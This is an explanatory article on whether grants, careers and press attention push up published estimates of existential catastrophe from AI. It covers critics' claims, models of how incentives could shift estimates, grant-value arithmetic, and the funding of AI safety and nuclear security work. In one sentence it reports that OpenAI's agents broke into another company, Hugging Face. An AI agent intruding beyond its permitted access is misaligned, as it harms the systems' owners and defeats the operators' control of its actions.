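# Funding, career and media incentives toward high catastrophe estimates

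## The claim that alarm pays, and four ways it could be true

Researchers, company founders and campaigners sometimes estimate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI), an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The informal name for the AI estimate is p(doom). Some critics argue that published estimates are too high because high ones bring the people who publish them far more grants, jobs, book sales and press attention than low ones do.

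Outsiders can observe only a stated estimate, the probability that a person or organization gives in public or in a survey. It may differ from what they privately believe. Stated estimates vary widely from one risk to another. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, published a full set in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, according to the EA Crux Project's table of his figures. In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he gave 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and 1 in 6 for all risks together.

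Ord warned his readers that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if his figure for AI were three times too high and his figure for nuclear war three times too low, AI would still be about eleven times as dangerous. But a single threefold error would erase his ranking of AI above engineered pandemics.

People disagree about AI alone just as widely. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, a blog post that rejects part of the critics' case, lists several views. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has given a figure between 10% and 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, says about 80%. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and now runs an AI company, says he isn't worried. (These statements cover different periods and slightly different outcomes, so the comparison is rough.)

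There is no record of past existential catastrophes to check p(doom) estimates against. A weather forecaster who shades her figures to please an employer will be found out when they don't match the weather, but someone who shades a p(doom) will be found out too late to matter, if at all. This is why suspicion about motives grows so easily here.

### What Andreessen, Ng and Sacks allege

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the charge in a June 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. He borrowed a distinction that economists draw from the history of Prohibition. As SiliconANGLE (2023) summarized it, "Baptists" are the missionaries of a moral panic and "Bootleggers" are those who profit from the regulation that follows. Andreessen added that an apparent Baptist who receives a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a Bootlegger too. He named AI safety experts, AI ethicists and AI risk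 researchers, and wrote that "they are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately."

As evidence he pointed to the existence of these professions, to wealthy donors such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and to banking reform after 2008, which he said the big banks had captured. He gave no salaries, no comparison between the estimates of paid and unpaid people, and no example of someone whose estimate rose after a grant. He also offered two explanations that don't depend on anyone being paid. He suggested that some builders of AI confess guilt to claim credit for something momentous, and that others belong to what he called a millenarian cult.

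Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, gave a longer list of incentives in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter to readers of his newsletter, The Batch. He wrote it with California's proposed AI safety law, SB-1047, in mind, and most of the list concerns companies that use alarm to hinder rivals or excite investors. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes a different charge, that large AI companies flood public debate with possible future risks, whereas cigarette makers facing regulation in the 1950s sowed doubt about the science. Ng also described individuals he had seen begin with mild statements about danger, receive attention and praise for them, and become "more alarmist over time". He said some then kept going because they wanted to stay consistent with their earlier statements.

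This is the most specific mechanism that any of the three critics offers, but it rests on Ng's own observation, and he gives no names or count. An obvious alternative explanation is that people grew more worried because AI systems were improving quickly in those years. If they also happened to be invited onto more podcasts, they would have looked the same to him.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI and crypto czar, made the largest claim in November 2025, when he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its "propaganda money" (Roytburg 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Fortune). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that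 tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* follows the movement's shift from global poverty to AI. By Weiss-Blatt's count, these donors have put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI, and Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is by far the largest donor.

Sacks cited a poll as evidence of the money's effect. It found that 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States thought that AI's benefits outweigh its harms. Fortune (2026) reported that he returned to national differences in optimism in a later conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce. The comparison is weak evidence for his claim, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides the grants of American philanthropists. A before-and-after comparison within one country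 would have been more relevant. The poll question also has little to do with extinction. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which "are not the ones the billionaires talk about". If he is right, most people's worries about AI are different from the one the donors funded.

The sums cited in this accusation have since grown. In 2026 the New York Post publicized a report in which the Bull Moose Project said that a donor network around Moskovitz had already spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the newspaper's presentation deceptive. By the Bull Moose Project's own count, about $611 million, roughly a tenth of the $5.9 billion, went to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organizations.

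The accusers have interests too. Andreessen and Sacks are technology investors, and by April 2026 Sacks had launched an AI super PAC, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Ng told his readers that he strongly favors open source. Anyone who trusts a warning less because of who funds it should treat reassurance the same way.

### Four routes from a reward to a number

Andreessen, Ng and Sacks do not distinguish between several ways a reward could influence an estimate. Separating these ways is useful because each implies a different outcome if the reward went away.

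**Selection** raises a group's average estimate by changing who joins, gets hired or gets quoted, without changing anyone's view. Take ten people whose sincere estimates are 0.1, 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. Their mean is 9.5% and their median 3.5%. A funder sets up an institute and hires the five whose estimates are 5% or above. The staff's estimates, still sincere, have a mean of 18% and a median of 10%. A reporter who surveys "the people working on the problem" will get a mean about twice that of the original ten.

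Much the same selection would happen if the funder never asked about estimates, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1% has little reason to spend a career on it and so is unlikely to apply. Selection can also lower an average. An employer who preferred calm staff could hire the five people who did not get jobs, whose mean estimate is 0.9%, and truthfully report that its experts see almost no danger.

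If the funder then closes the institute, the five find other work and keep their estimates. The mean of all ten stays at 9.5% throughout, and the 18% figure disappears only because the five are no longer a group.

Some of the evidence cited against the critics is also consistent with selection. Astral Codex Ten's post points out that Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in February 2015, ten months before he started OpenAI, and that Dario Amodei was debating the danger in 2013, years before he co-founded Anthropic. Profits from those companies cannot have caused these earlier statements. But selection would produce a field in which worried people start the organizations and then recruit others like themselves.

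**Belief change** means that a reward or a role alters what a person sincerely thinks the probability is. Andreessen's talk of a cult belongs here, and so does Ng's story about praise, if the people he watched came to believe what they were saying. Suppose the five hired people spend some years among colleagues who take the danger for granted, and each person's estimate rises by a fifth, which lifts the staff mean from 18% to 21.6%. A critic who compares that with the original 9.5% may blame the job for the whole gap of about 12 points, but 8.5 of those points come from hiring alone. Only asking the same people before and after they took the job would separate the two effects.

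A person whose belief has changed sincerely holds the new one, so it does not revert as soon as the reward stops. Their estimate might fall gradually over the years if they spend time with different people. If Ng is right about the pressure to stay consistent, it might not change at all. A confidential survey would not detect the effect, since the person would give the same answer there as in public.

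**Strategic reporting** means stating a figure one does not believe because it brings a reward. If the reward, or just the speaker's name, is removed, the stated figure should immediately move to the private belief. Comparing public statements with confidential ones can therefore test for this. Group averages are a poor guide. If the person at 2% claims 5% to get a job at the institute, the staff grows to six and its mean stated estimate falls from 18% to 15.8%, because the newcomer claims barely enough to be hired.

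There are signs of such pressure in both directions. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a news report on AI policy in Washington, quotes an AI and biosecurity researcher who thought lawmakers were taking existential risk from AI as a given on little evidence, and who asked for anonymity "to avoid losing funding". In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, a 2026 newsletter post, thezvi claims that AI companies discourage current staff from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure, and that interviews on the subject therefore come mainly from former staff. One anonymous source and one blogger's reading of who gives interviews don't measure how strong either pressure is, but they are a reason not to assume that strategic reporting only pushes estimates up. People can also keep their estimates to themselves, and an average of the published estimates won't show that any are missing.

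**Amplification** happens when media, publishers or campaigns spread some estimates more widely than others. If a television producer books only the person at 50%, the audience hears a figure five times the mean of all ten estimates. Sacks's accusation is mostly of this type, since he claims that donors bought a publicity campaign.

In September 2026, for example, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would destroy humanity within ten years at more than 10%, a figure Hinton called "not unreasonable" on the BBC's Newsnight. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* says that none of this was new, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out the danger in a 2014 book. The claim had changed far less than the size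 of its audience. Prospect acknowledges that unease about the pace of AI was already building, so the press's demand for alarming stories may not fully explain the attention.

If attention were no longer rewarded, the ten people would keep their beliefs and a survey of all ten would give the same result, but the public would hear a different mix of their views.

### What an incentive can and cannot prove

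Even if a critic proved that alarmed people get grants and calm people don't, that wouldn't show that the money changed anyone's estimate. Every grantee might hold the same estimate they would have held without the money, as the five at the institute did. To show an effect, a critic would need to compare the same people's estimates before and after a grant, the estimates of similar people with and without funding, or public answers with confidential ones. Andreessen, Ng and Sacks offer no such comparison.

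Proof of influence would not be evidence of how large the risk is. If the true chance in the ten-person example were 20%, the institute's 18% would be closer to it than the original 9.5%, and the funder's hiring would have improved the average. If the true chance were 1%, the five rejected applicants would have the more accurate figure.

Two of the accusers grant the general point. Andreessen writes that identifying the actors and impugning their motives isn't enough, and goes on to argue that AI has no goals because it is not alive. Ng says that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that he prefers to argue about policies on their merits. Adelstein, on the other side of the debate, likewise writes that the agreement of some wealthy people that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, though skeptical of p(doom), complains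 that speculation about corporate motives has crowded out careful examination of how a catastrophe would happen.

Incentives matter to a listener who can't follow the technical arguments and has to rely on testimony. In an invented example, an expert with nothing to gain raises the alarm in 80% of cases where a danger is serious and in 20% of cases where it isn't. A listener who started out thinking there was a 50% chance of serious danger should move to 80% on hearing the alarm. If a reward then induces half of the experts who would have kept quiet to speak up, the alarm sounds in 90% of the serious cases and 60% of the others, and the same listener should move only to 60%. The reward removes most of the alarm's value as evidence, but it gives the listener no reason to go below the original 50%.

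## What a probability does in a philanthropic grant decision

A high estimate can attract grant money only if it affects what the people awarding the grants decide. Suppose a foundation wants to do as much good as possible with each dollar. It can estimate the value of a grant like this:

value per dollar = (probability of the catastrophe × fraction of that probability the grant removes × what is at stake) ÷ cost

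The probability in this formula is the foundation's own. An applicant's stated estimate matters only as far as it moves the foundation's.

In an example with invented figures, a foundation compares two risks, one with a 10% probability this century and the other with a 0.1% probability. Either catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and a $10 million grant would remove one ten-thousandth of either risk. The grant would save 80,000 lives in expectation if spent on the 10% risk, at $125 each, and 800 if spent on the 0.1% risk, at $12,500 each. If the foundation could instead save lives through a health charity for $5,000 each, it would fund work on the 10% risk but not on the 0.1% risk.

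In this case the probability determines the decision. The break-even point is 0.25%, so a group working on the smaller risk could win its grant by persuading the foundation that the probability is 0.3% rather than 0.1%.

The result changes if the foundation accepts longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a major moral priority now. If extinction would also prevent 10 trillion future lives, the grant against the 0.1% risk saves a million lives in expectation, at about $10 each, and the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 500,000. Almost any risk someone can describe in detail would exceed that probability. The grant against the 10% risk still saves a hundred times as many lives in expectation, which matters if the foundation can't afford both grants.

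Different stakes can reverse even that ranking. Suppose the 10% risk would kill 80 million people, after which humanity would recover, while the 0.1% risk would end humanity. If the foundation counts only people alive today, each grant saves an expected 800 lives. If it also counts the 10 trillion future people, the grant against the 0.1% risk is worth about 1,250 times as much as the other, and it would stay ahead even if the foundation cut its estimate of that risk a hundredfold.

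Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has described the early AI grants in much this way. In a Semafor interview, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he explains why the organization took up AI safety about ten years ago, when most people found the subject weird. He says it was "a low probability, but a really big outcome, and that justifies this attention."

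Berger was looking back after a decade in which, as he told Smith, the early bets had come to look prescient, so he had some reason to present the story favorably. But Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) supports his account. It argued that some relatively unlikely disasters could do so much damage that their expected harm was substantial, but said that Open Philanthropy had no credible estimates of their likelihood. It also argued that governments and companies might neglect such risks because the consequences would be so widely shared.

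If that was the reasoning, nobody needed a frightening number to get the first grants, which counts against the simplest form of the critics' charge. But it doesn't settle much, because Berger didn't say how low "low" was. Ord's 1 in 10 for AI and a figure of 1 in 1,000 are both low in the ordinary sense, yet only the 1 in 10 would have passed in the example that counted only people alive today.

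### When a higher risk is not worth more

The grant formula treats what is at stake as fixed, whatever the probability. But a civilization that faces a 20% chance of extinction every century can't expect a long future, so it has less to lose. David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, worked out the consequences in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), using a model developed by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the model, each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, and the chance of extinction in each century is r.

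Humanity gets through i centuries with probability (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now let a grant cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later centuries alone. The chance of getting through this century rises by fr. If humanity does get through, it has this century's v plus everything afterwards, v(1 − r)/r, and these add up to v/r. The grant is therefore worth

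fr × v/r = fv

and the risk has dropped out. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, with five centuries' worth of value behind them. Halving a 2% risk adds one point, with fifty centuries' worth behind it. Both are worth half a century. A funder who accepted this model would pay nothing extra for a higher estimate, as long as the project removed the same fraction of the risk.

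If a project instead reduces the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, a higher risk estimate makes it less valuable. A one-point reduction is worth half a century when the risk is 2% and a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

It may seem unfair to assume that every century is worth the same, since later centuries could hold more people with longer and better lives. Thorstad tried this, and it made high estimates look worse. If the value of a century grows in a straight line, so that the tenth is worth ten times v, the grant is worth fv/r. If it grows with the square, so that the tenth is worth a hundred times v, the grant is worth fv(2 − r)/r². For a grant that removes a tenth of this century's risk, the results are:

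| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v |

Growth never makes a grant less valuable, but it adds far more value when the risk is low, because then humanity has a good chance of reaching the valuable later centuries.

People who give high estimates answer that the danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, risk stays at r for N centuries and then, if humanity survives, drops to a much lower level s. If the dangerous period lasts only this century, the grant is worth fr × v/s. This is the original grant formula with v/s as the stakes, so doubling the probability doubles the value of the grant.

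A longer dangerous period weakens the case, because humanity also has to survive the remaining N − 1 dangerous centuries before it reaches safety. Most of a useful grant's value then comes from the term fr(1 − r)^(N−1), multiplied by the value of the safe future. Take a risk of 20% that later falls to 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries if the danger lasts for two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts for ten and 0.1 if it lasts for fifty. (Thorstad's text gives 160 for the two-century case, but his formula and his own table give 16.)

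*High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper for a philosophy journal, compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on staying alive makes sense if the danger will pass after the weekend. If it will last all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

The case for cutting this century's risk is also strongest at a particular risk estimate, which depends on how long the danger lasts. The term r(1 − r)^(N−1) is largest when r equals 1/N, which is 50% per century if the danger lasts two centuries and 10% if it lasts ten. If the danger lasts ten centuries with a 50% risk in each, humanity is very unlikely to reach the safe future, and cutting this century's risk is no more likely to secure it than if the risk were 0.1% per century.

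Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so soon. He considers whether humanity will become wiser, richer societies will buy more safety, or people will settle other planets, and finds none of these hopes strong enough. A Mars colony, for example, would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 this century, and the colony would offer much less protection against a hostile AI or an engineered disease. However, Thorstad explicitly leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that can manage the other risks. That may be the most important case for someone funding AI safety, so his doubts don't settle the question for them.

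Open Philanthropy had heard the argument before it wrote its 2014 report. Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told its researchers in 2013 that the value of reducing existential risk depends on how the risk changes over time. He gave several reasons to expect the risk to fall, including that technological surprises should become rarer as technology approaches its limits. He also warned of another selection effect, in which people who think existential risk is large are more likely to write about it and so make a disproportionate share of the published predictions.

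### Why near-certain doom is a poor pitch

In the main comparisons, Thorstad assumes that a project removes the same fraction of the risk however large the risk is. That is doubtful for very high estimates. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% usually believes that many things would have to go right to avoid it, and that one more research project therefore wouldn't help much.

One way to allow for this is to measure a grant's effect in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero at 50%, about −4.6 at 1% and about +4.6 at 99%. As *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains, this scale stretches out probabilities near zero and one, where small differences can matter a great deal.

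A simple model gives a reason to think research might work this way. Suppose humanity avoids catastrophe if the quality of its safety research exceeds some threshold, and uncertainty about that quality follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one). Each extra unit of quality then lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by the same amount, wherever the threshold lies. A pessimist and an optimist could agree about how good a project is and disagree only about how far away the threshold is.

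They would still disagree about what the project achieves. A small reduction d in the log-odds lowers the probability by about d × p(1 − p). For a reduction of 0.1, that means:

| Estimate before the grant | Estimate after | Percentage points removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 47.5% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 89.1% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 98.9% | 0.1 |

The same work removes about 25 times as much risk for a funder who puts the probability of catastrophe at 50% as for one who puts it at 99%. The funder at 99% gets no more risk reduction for the money than a funder at 1%. If an applicant convinced a foundation that catastrophe was nearly certain, the foundation would have good reason to spend its money on something else.

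This holds for small grants, but someone whose estimate is 99% could instead propose something enormous, such as a worldwide halt to AI development. If the halt lowered the log-odds by 4.6, the risk would fall 49 points, from 99% to 50%. It would also lower a 50% risk by 49 points, to 1%. A measure that large removes the most risk when the estimate is about 91%. So people with very high estimates have a reason to ask for drastic action, and find it hard to justify a modest research grant.

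### The highest number on a list

Even if everyone reports honestly and nobody's beliefs respond to money, a funder who compares many estimates and backs the highest will usually back one that is too high. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse.

If ten causes each carry a true risk of 0.1%, and researchers estimate each risk independently, the highest estimate will probably be far too high even if no researcher is biased. Suppose the estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, and their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so about two thirds fall within a factor of ten of the truth. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top estimate is typically about 10^1.54, or 35, times too high. A foundation comparing the ten causes will then see one with an estimated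 risk of about 3.5%. If it funds that cause, an outsider will find that the funded researchers gave a far higher estimate than the unfunded ones, just as if the money had raised the estimate, even though the estimate came first.

The curse also applies to the other terms in the grant formula. Suppose the estimates of the fraction of risk removed and of the stakes each have an independent error as large as the error in the probability. The best-looking of ten equally good grants will then typically seem about 460 times as valuable as it is.

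The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026) applied the idea to existential risk on a much larger scale in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, simulating a researcher who evaluates 100 threats. The true probabilities start at 1 in 10 million and follow a power law with an exponent of 2, which makes a threat ten times as dangerous about a tenth as common. The errors in the researcher's estimates have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, based on how widely experts disagree in surveys. In the median run, the top threat's estimated probability was about 60,000 times too high. The estimate was around 1%, while the true probability was around 1 in a million.

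The size of the exaggeration depends heavily on these settings. With 10 threats instead of 100, the median exaggeration fell to a factor of about 1,000, and each extra order of magnitude in the errors multiplied it by about 100. Even when the simulated researcher underestimated every threat by an average factor of 1,000, the top estimate was still about ten times too high, so the exaggeration did not require an alarmist researcher.

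Another run is more relevant to ranking AI against older dangers. Half of the threats were "grounded", with errors of one order of magnitude, and half were "speculative", with errors of two. The true risks followed the same distribution in both groups. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, although the grounded threat was actually about four times as dangerous as the speculative one. As titotal points out, Ord's gap between AI and nuclear war is smaller, at 100 times. If Ord thought his AI figure was much less certain than his nuclear figure, he could reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the greater threat, though this doesn't show that it is.

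One of the readers who objected in the comments, dan.pandori, argued that the settings fully explain the result, because the true risks in the model vary far too little and the errors perhaps too much. The arithmetic supports this. The true risks have a standard deviation of about 0.4 orders of magnitude, against 2 for the errors, so the model's settings make the ranking nearly all noise. In reply, titotal reran the model with more widely spread risks and smaller errors and found a median exaggeration of over 100 times, which is far below 50,000 but still worrying.

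Another commenter, Jack_S, correctly objected that the model leaves out dangerous threats by assumption. With these settings, there is only about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability above 1%, so the simulation can't be evidence that AI's true probability is below 1%. Jack_S added that the simulated researcher never learns from evidence, and that several people independently identified AI as a danger, often before anyone had ranked it or estimated its probability. Independent judgments would weaken the curse, since their errors would partly cancel. The post's answer is that the people who study existential risk are closely connected and may have adopted one another's mistakes. How independent they were is a historical question that a simulation can't answer.

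In a comment, MaxReith pointed out that if all the errors are about equally large, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best choice for a funder, even though its estimate is inflated. Picking a threat with a lower estimate can be better only when some estimates are much noisier than others. This matters for incentives because a foundation that ignores differences in noise will tend to fund the most speculative claims, while one that adjusts for them will discount those claims.

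GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, does make such adjustments. It cuts its estimate for deworming by a factor of about eight because so much of the evidence comes from one trial. The post reports finding no similar correction among people who estimate existential risks. It isn't obvious how large that correction should be, because a funder needs some idea of the normal range before pulling a surprising estimate back toward it. Jim Buhler, another commenter, doubted that anyone has any idea of a range that covers both health charities and existential risks.

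### What an applicant would gain by exaggerating

A foundation that used this arithmetic would not always value a project more when the estimated risk was higher. If the danger lasts only for this century and the project lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by 0.1, raising the foundation's estimate from 0.1% to 10% makes the project look about 90 times as valuable. Raising it from 10% to 50% multiplies the value by only 2.8, and raising it from 50% to 99% divides the value by 25. Applicants who sincerely think the risk is tiny therefore have the most to gain from exaggerating it, while those who already believe it is 20% have little to gain.

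An applicant who wants to make a grant look more valuable would do better to argue about terms other than the probability of catastrophe. In Thorstad's constant-risk model, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth a tenth of a century. If the foundation accepts that the risk will fall to 0.1% after this century, the same grant is worth 20 centuries, or 200 times as much, although the probability for this century hasn't changed. The ideal pitch therefore describes a risk that is serious but far from hopeless, that the applicant's project could reduce, and that will fall sharply if humanity gets through the next few decades. Ord's book fits this description fairly well, since he puts the overall risk this century at 1 in 6 and hopes that humanity will grow wiser. But someone who believed all this for good reasons could make the same case, so the fit isn't evidence that he wrote the book to please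 donors.

It is also unclear how closely real grantmakers follow the formula. Ben West, commenting on titotal's post, suggested that Coefficient Giving partly protects itself against inflated estimates by dividing its money among several worldviews, so that no single calculation directs all of it. In reply, another reader quoted a 2021 podcast interview with Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy. She said staff who funded work for the long-term future used numerical estimates far less than colleagues who compared present-day causes such as air pollution and migration. Some of the fields the long-term staff cared about had only about ten people, and they spent most of their effort persuading potential grantees that the subject was reasonable to work on at all. An applicant in one of those fields would have had little need to exaggerate the risk.

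## Who funds work on catastrophic risk, and what organizations need to survive

The fields Cotra was describing have since become well funded, and most of the money still comes from one fortune. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away so far, Smith reports. They give mainly through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient, which Tuna chairs, recommends nearly all of the foundation's grants. Coefficient has been looking for other donors, who provided over $200 million of the roughly $1 billion it directed to all causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). That leaves about 80% from Good Ventures.

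Coefficient's total giving rose by more than half that year, and its giving to AI safety and biosecurity more than doubled. The head of that grantmaking published the figures in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026):

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
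| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

(Fieldbuilding means recruiting and training people.) In August 2026, Coefficient committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Some of these commitments cover several years, so the grantees won't spend all the money at once.

The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on making AI systems do what people intend. That grant nearly equals the 2024 total. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, gets more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gets $68 million over three. Epoch's staff could do their job just as well if they thought a catastrophe was unlikely.

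Coefficient gives two main reasons for hurrying. Many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they used to, perhaps within a few years, and so does the head of the program. Coefficient also expects a wave of new donors and wants organizations to be large enough to use the donors' money well. Berger's letter adds that better AI systems made safety experiments more practical, so that by early 2025 the field lacked money and people more than ideas. Neither document cites a higher probability of catastrophe as a reason for the increase.

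Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive can influence Coefficient. Berger writes that people who expected it soon have predicted recent progress much better than he did, though he notes that extrapolating from recent trends is also how bubbles form. An applicant who wanted to please Coefficient in 2026 might therefore do better to forecast an earlier date than a higher p(doom). A false date is riskier to state, however, because everyone will know it was wrong within a few years.

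An applicant has to convince only a few people. To speed up decisions, Coefficient now requires active approval for a typical grant from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient also influences money it doesn't control. When the research group Forethought sought $3.9 million to carry an expanded budget to June 2027, it told donors in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that Coefficient and Longview, another adviser to philanthropists, were both recommending it to their networks.

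The OpenAI Foundation may soon be a funder of similar size. It owns a stake in OpenAI worth about $130 billion and plans to give at least $1 billion in 2026, up from $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer (2026). But the 2026 total also covers medical research, jobs and community programs, and the foundation had not said how much would go to its "AI resilience" program, which includes the safety of AI models and defense against biological threats.

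### The donors' own stakes in AI companies

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Forbes India estimated his and Tuna's stake at $500 million in mid-November 2025. Tuna said they had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle early that year to return any large gains to philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They own no part of OpenAI, although their foundation gave $30 million to its nonprofit in 2017.

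After the transfer, a rise in Anthropic's value no longer makes the couple richer, but it still gives them more to donate. The stake is small compared with Moskovitz's personal fortune of $11 billion and the roughly $10 billion in Good Ventures. It is also unclear whether the stake gives them a reason to encourage public fear of AI or to calm it. Fear might help Anthropic by attracting customers who want a careful supplier, or by bringing regulation that burdens smaller rivals more. But a halt to advanced AI development, which some of the most worried people want, would probably destroy much of the stake's value.

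The expected stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create a much larger financial interest. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees will have about $370 billion for charity. Giving away a tenth of that each year would mean about $37 billion a year. Berger told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he had basically no idea how much of the money it would handle.

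OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate how its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Redwood depends on grants from Coefficient. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that relying on donors whose wealth is in AI shares would tie the budget for scrutinizing AI companies to those companies' share prices. If the shares collapsed, donors would have less to spend on such work.

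A group hoping for gifts from Anthropic's employees would have a reason to sound worried, since some of those employees have said publicly that they are worried. It would also have a reason not to demand that the company close. Most of this money hasn't arrived yet, so it is a poor explanation for estimates that people published years ago.

### What happened when MacArthur left the nuclear field

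A frightening risk is not enough to attract money, as groups that work on nuclear weapons found when they lost their largest funder. The MacArthur Foundation had given $460 million to nuclear security over three decades, and gave another $100 million between 2015 and 2020, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. After a review in late 2020, it decided to leave the field, with a final $30 million to ease the transition.

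MacArthur's latest nuclear program had aimed to halt the production of new material for bombs, but the review found no "line of sight" to that goal, POLITICO (2021) reported. In terms of the grant formula, the foundation had lost confidence in how much of the risk its money could remove. It didn't say that the danger had fallen, and its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* still described reducing nuclear risk as "an existential issue."

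Estimates of the lost funding differ. Todd (2024), in *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*, wrote that annual philanthropic funding fell from $50 million to $30 million and that people with decades of experience would no longer find jobs. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put the gap after 2023 at only about $5 million a year, but that was after subtracting money from new donors such as Longview. Funding was also unstable before the exit. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* gives totals of $45.9 million for 2016, $83.7 million for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021, so the size of the fall depends heavily on the starting year. Even $50 million a year for the whole field would be less than Redwood's latest grant.

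The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on interviews with 68 people, including grantees, experts and other funders. Ten of the field's central organizations had received $12.8 million of the foundation's final funding, partly to help them find other donors. Nearly half found some replacement funding. Most still worried about whether they could continue as before, and a couple thought that they or the field were in crisis. A few grantees said that women and people of color who had recently entered the field were the first to leave because of scarce money and poor working conditions.

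The field's warnings did not become milder as funding fell. The evaluation describes global risks as "heightened". The arms control analyst Michael Krepon wrote in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that the exit came "at a bad time", with Washington's relations with Beijing and Moscow worsening. These statements give no probabilities, so they don't show whether anyone's estimate changed.

They are also weak evidence about incentives. If groups had exaggerated the danger to keep MacArthur's grants, they would have had the same reason to exaggerate it to the donors they hoped would replace MacArthur. Meanwhile, Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave everyone in the field a reason to worry more. The episode shows that a major funder can believe a risk is grave and still stop paying for work on it.

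### What a group loses if its estimate falls

MacArthur could move its money to other causes, but a group whose name, staff and donors are all tied to one risk can't switch as easily. If it announced that the risk was negligible, it would be giving a reason to shut itself down.

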